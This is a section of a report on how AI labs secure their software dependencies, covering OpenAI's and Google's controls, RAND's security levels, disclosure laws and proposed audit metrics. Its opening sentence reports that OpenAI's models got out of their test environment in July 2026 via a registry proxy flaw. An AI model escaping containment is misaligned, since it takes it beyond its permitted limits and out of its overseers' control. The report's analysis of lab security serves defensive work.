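A flaw in a registry proxy played a part in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got out of their test environment. A registry proxy is a complicated program that many machines rely on, so a lab has to protect it about as carefully as the machines behind it.

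OpenAI's plan for its research systems includes several changes that affect packages:

- Research clusters will be able to connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations.
- High-risk workloads will have no internet access, direct or indirect, apart from a service that supplies stored copies of online material where a task needs them.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that those workloads can still reach, which would include a registry proxy.
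- Automated tests will look for vulnerabilities in software components and supporting services, as well as in the way OpenAI has configured them.

OpenAI had already removed a login to the proxy that many research workloads shared. The infrastructure plan doesn't mention pinning or release-age delays, perhaps because its main purpose is to keep AI models contained. Containment would limit what a hostile package could steal, but even a perfectly isolated proxy can serve a malicious release if it isn't set to delay new ones.

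Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's account. After both package attacks, OpenAI hired forensics firms, which it didn't name. For the July incident, OpenAI (2026) asked the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and worked with two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. These reviews covered particular events, and OpenAI hasn't described any of them as a test of how well it vets or pins packages.

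### Google and other developers

Google relies heavily on provenance. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company is adapting its older software controls to AI. One of these, Binary Authorization for Borg, checks where a program came from before letting it run on Google's clusters. Google also uses cryptographic signatures, which reveal later changes to a file, and the SLSA standard for build records.

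In this approach, datasets count as dependencies too. Google wants a tamper-proof record of what went into each model, including the data, and of each step that filtered or changed that data. If a package or dataset later turned out to be malicious, Google could use the record to find the affected models.

Chaudhuri and colleagues use Log4j, a Java logging package whose serious flaw became public in 2021, to explain why the record has to include indirect dependencies. Some programs depended on Log4j through as many as twelve layers of other packages, so a company that recorded only its direct dependencies would have missed it.

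The paper dates from April 2024, before the attacks on LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack. The malicious TanStack releases had valid records of their origin, so checking those records wouldn't have exposed them. Google's records would still help find every affected system afterwards. It's also safer for a company to trust records of its own builds than records from a stranger's build system.

Incident reports don't allow a similar comparison for Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek. Meta's response to the Llama Stack flaw and Mistral's response to the TanStack attack don't show how either company approves or pins packages.

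### What RAND asks of software suppliers

In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a widely used set of security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers a lab should be able to stop and the measures it would probably need to stop them. A lab at one level must also meet the requirements of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers | Main requirements for outside software |
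|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check the reputation of important software before using it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Have the security team review every new supplier |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Track all installed software, and require suppliers with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the lab |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their operations | Run only approved software, all of it meeting SLSA Level 3 |
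| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Use only software from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source |

The first two levels would have done little against the known package attacks, because PyTorch, LiteLLM and Axios all had good reputations. Reviewing suppliers makes sense for companies with contracts, but the volunteer behind a small package may have no security policy to review. The software inventory at SL3 wouldn't keep out a malicious release either, though it would show a lab where the release had been installed.

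The requirements become much stricter at SL4. RAND warns that popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't pass a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. The SLSA Level 3 requirement is also demanding, since npm's built-in attestations don't meet it. A package can meet Level 3 while depending on others that don't, so RAND asks labs to check the whole dependency tree separately.

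None of RAND's supply-chain measures mentions release-age delays or pinning by hash, the two defences that worked best against the known attacks. SL3 does include something close to a lockfile. The lab keeps a read-only, hashed copy of all the software that matters to the security of its weights, and frequently compares it with the software it is running. The comparison can reveal changes made after installation, but it offers little protection if the original copy was malicious.

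RAND's update deadlines can also conflict with a delay before installing new releases. At SL3, personal devices must install critical security updates within two days, and production systems within seven. A lab that waited a week before installing any release would miss the two-day deadline unless it exempted security fixes.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on frontier labs' security, puts the labs at roughly SL3. That could be right, but the public accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI don't give enough detail to confirm it for packages. Anthropic's scoring of new packages goes further than the reputation check at SL1, and OpenAI's provenance software is a step towards SL4. But a lab with one measure from a higher level isn't necessarily at that level, because it might still lack something basic.

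RAND designed these levels to prevent theft of weights, and its report mostly leaves out attacks that alter a model. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) cover both in a later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Under the draft, a lab would cut its most sensitive network off from the outside world. Machines with direct access to protected weights would run only the software they need, and the lab would have to test and sign all of it first. The lab would also investigate its suppliers' own suppliers, several layers back. For critical components with unacceptable supply-chain risks, it would develop its own versions and keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them.

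These rules would be hard to apply to an ordinary training framework with hundreds of packages, because researchers would have to wait for each update to pass. But a lab could keep the delays manageable by applying the strictest rules only near the weights, as the draft does, and running most experiments elsewhere.

Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could target software and training data together, which would make each attack more effective. Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with a hostile add-on and a single poisoned image is an example. The draft requires labs to hold outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, but states that nobody can yet reliably detect sophisticated poisoning.

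The draft's acknowledgements name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's head of information security. That shows some interest from the labs, but not that they follow the draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that the people named don't necessarily endorse all of it.

A hostile package could steal the techniques and know-how that make a lab's models better, as well as the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the idea of security levels to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways to steal it. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but this knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories. The TanStack malware reached some of OpenAI's source code through two employees' devices, without reaching a training cluster. A lab that pins packages carefully on its clusters but loosely on its laptops could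 therefore protect its weights and still have many of its methods stolen.

### What do labs have to disclose?

The labs' published safety frameworks describe what they will do as their models become more dangerous. In 2024, RAND found that these voluntary policies called for stronger security at higher levels of risk but didn't include concrete plans for it.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks. A framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. A hostile package could cause either, so the subject falls within the law. But the law doesn't require details about dependencies, and a developer could probably comply without mentioning them. The developer can also remove details from the published version to protect its security or trade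 secrets.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are unlikely to reveal many package attacks. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Theft of a password or source code isn't listed as an incident, so the law probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report what the Axios and TanStack malware did.

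New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The shorter deadline should help when an incident qualifies, but it won't make routine package controls more visible.

### What would outsiders need to know?

Four facts would make it much easier to judge a lab's exposure:

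| Fact | Public information so far |
|---|---|
| Share of dependencies pinned by hash | No figure in Anthropic's or OpenAI's accounts |
| Time to find and remove a bad version | OpenAI has dated its disclosures, but not the removal of the packages from each machine |
| Separation of training from developers' machines | Anthropic isolates most training and evaluation from production, and OpenAI is tightening its research network |
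| Results of outside audits | Reviews of particular incidents, not of package controls |

The share of packages a lab pins could be misleading, because a lab could pin every package on its main training cluster and none on its laptops, then report only the figure for the cluster. A better measure would also count the machines on which the lab enforces its package rules. If a lab had 5,000 machines and enforced the rules on 99% of them, 50 would still be unprotected, and the TanStack attack needed only two machines at OpenAI.

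Removal time is the time a lab takes to find every machine, stored container and internal mirror with the bad version, then delete it and replace any credentials it could have read. A lab could test the search before any attack by picking a harmless release at random and timing how long staff take to list every copy. If they take several days, a quick response from PyPI won't help the lab much.

Separation is harder to measure with a number. Even if a developer's laptop can't connect to a training cluster, code written on the laptop may end up there. It would help to know whether someone with one developer's stolen credentials could get new code or a new package into a training run. For sensitive code, RAND's SL3 requires approval from at least two people, with no way to bypass the rule. Whether the rule can be bypassed is worth testing, because in the second attack on LiteLLM, which produced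 version 1.107.0 in October 2026, the attacker used an owner's token to switch off an approval requirement.

Audits could answer these questions without exposing every detail. Labs have a fair reason to keep a full list of packages and versions private, because it would show attackers which maintainers to target. That reason is much weaker for a percentage, a removal time, or a short statement of what an auditor tested and found.

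Labs may also need help with the technical side of an audit. The think tank IFP notes that leading labs' codebases can run to billions of lines. It proposes that US security agencies develop better methods for analysing AI companies' software, including the dependencies between components, and share these methods with the companies. This would help labs find problems, but the public would see the results only if the labs or agencies published them.
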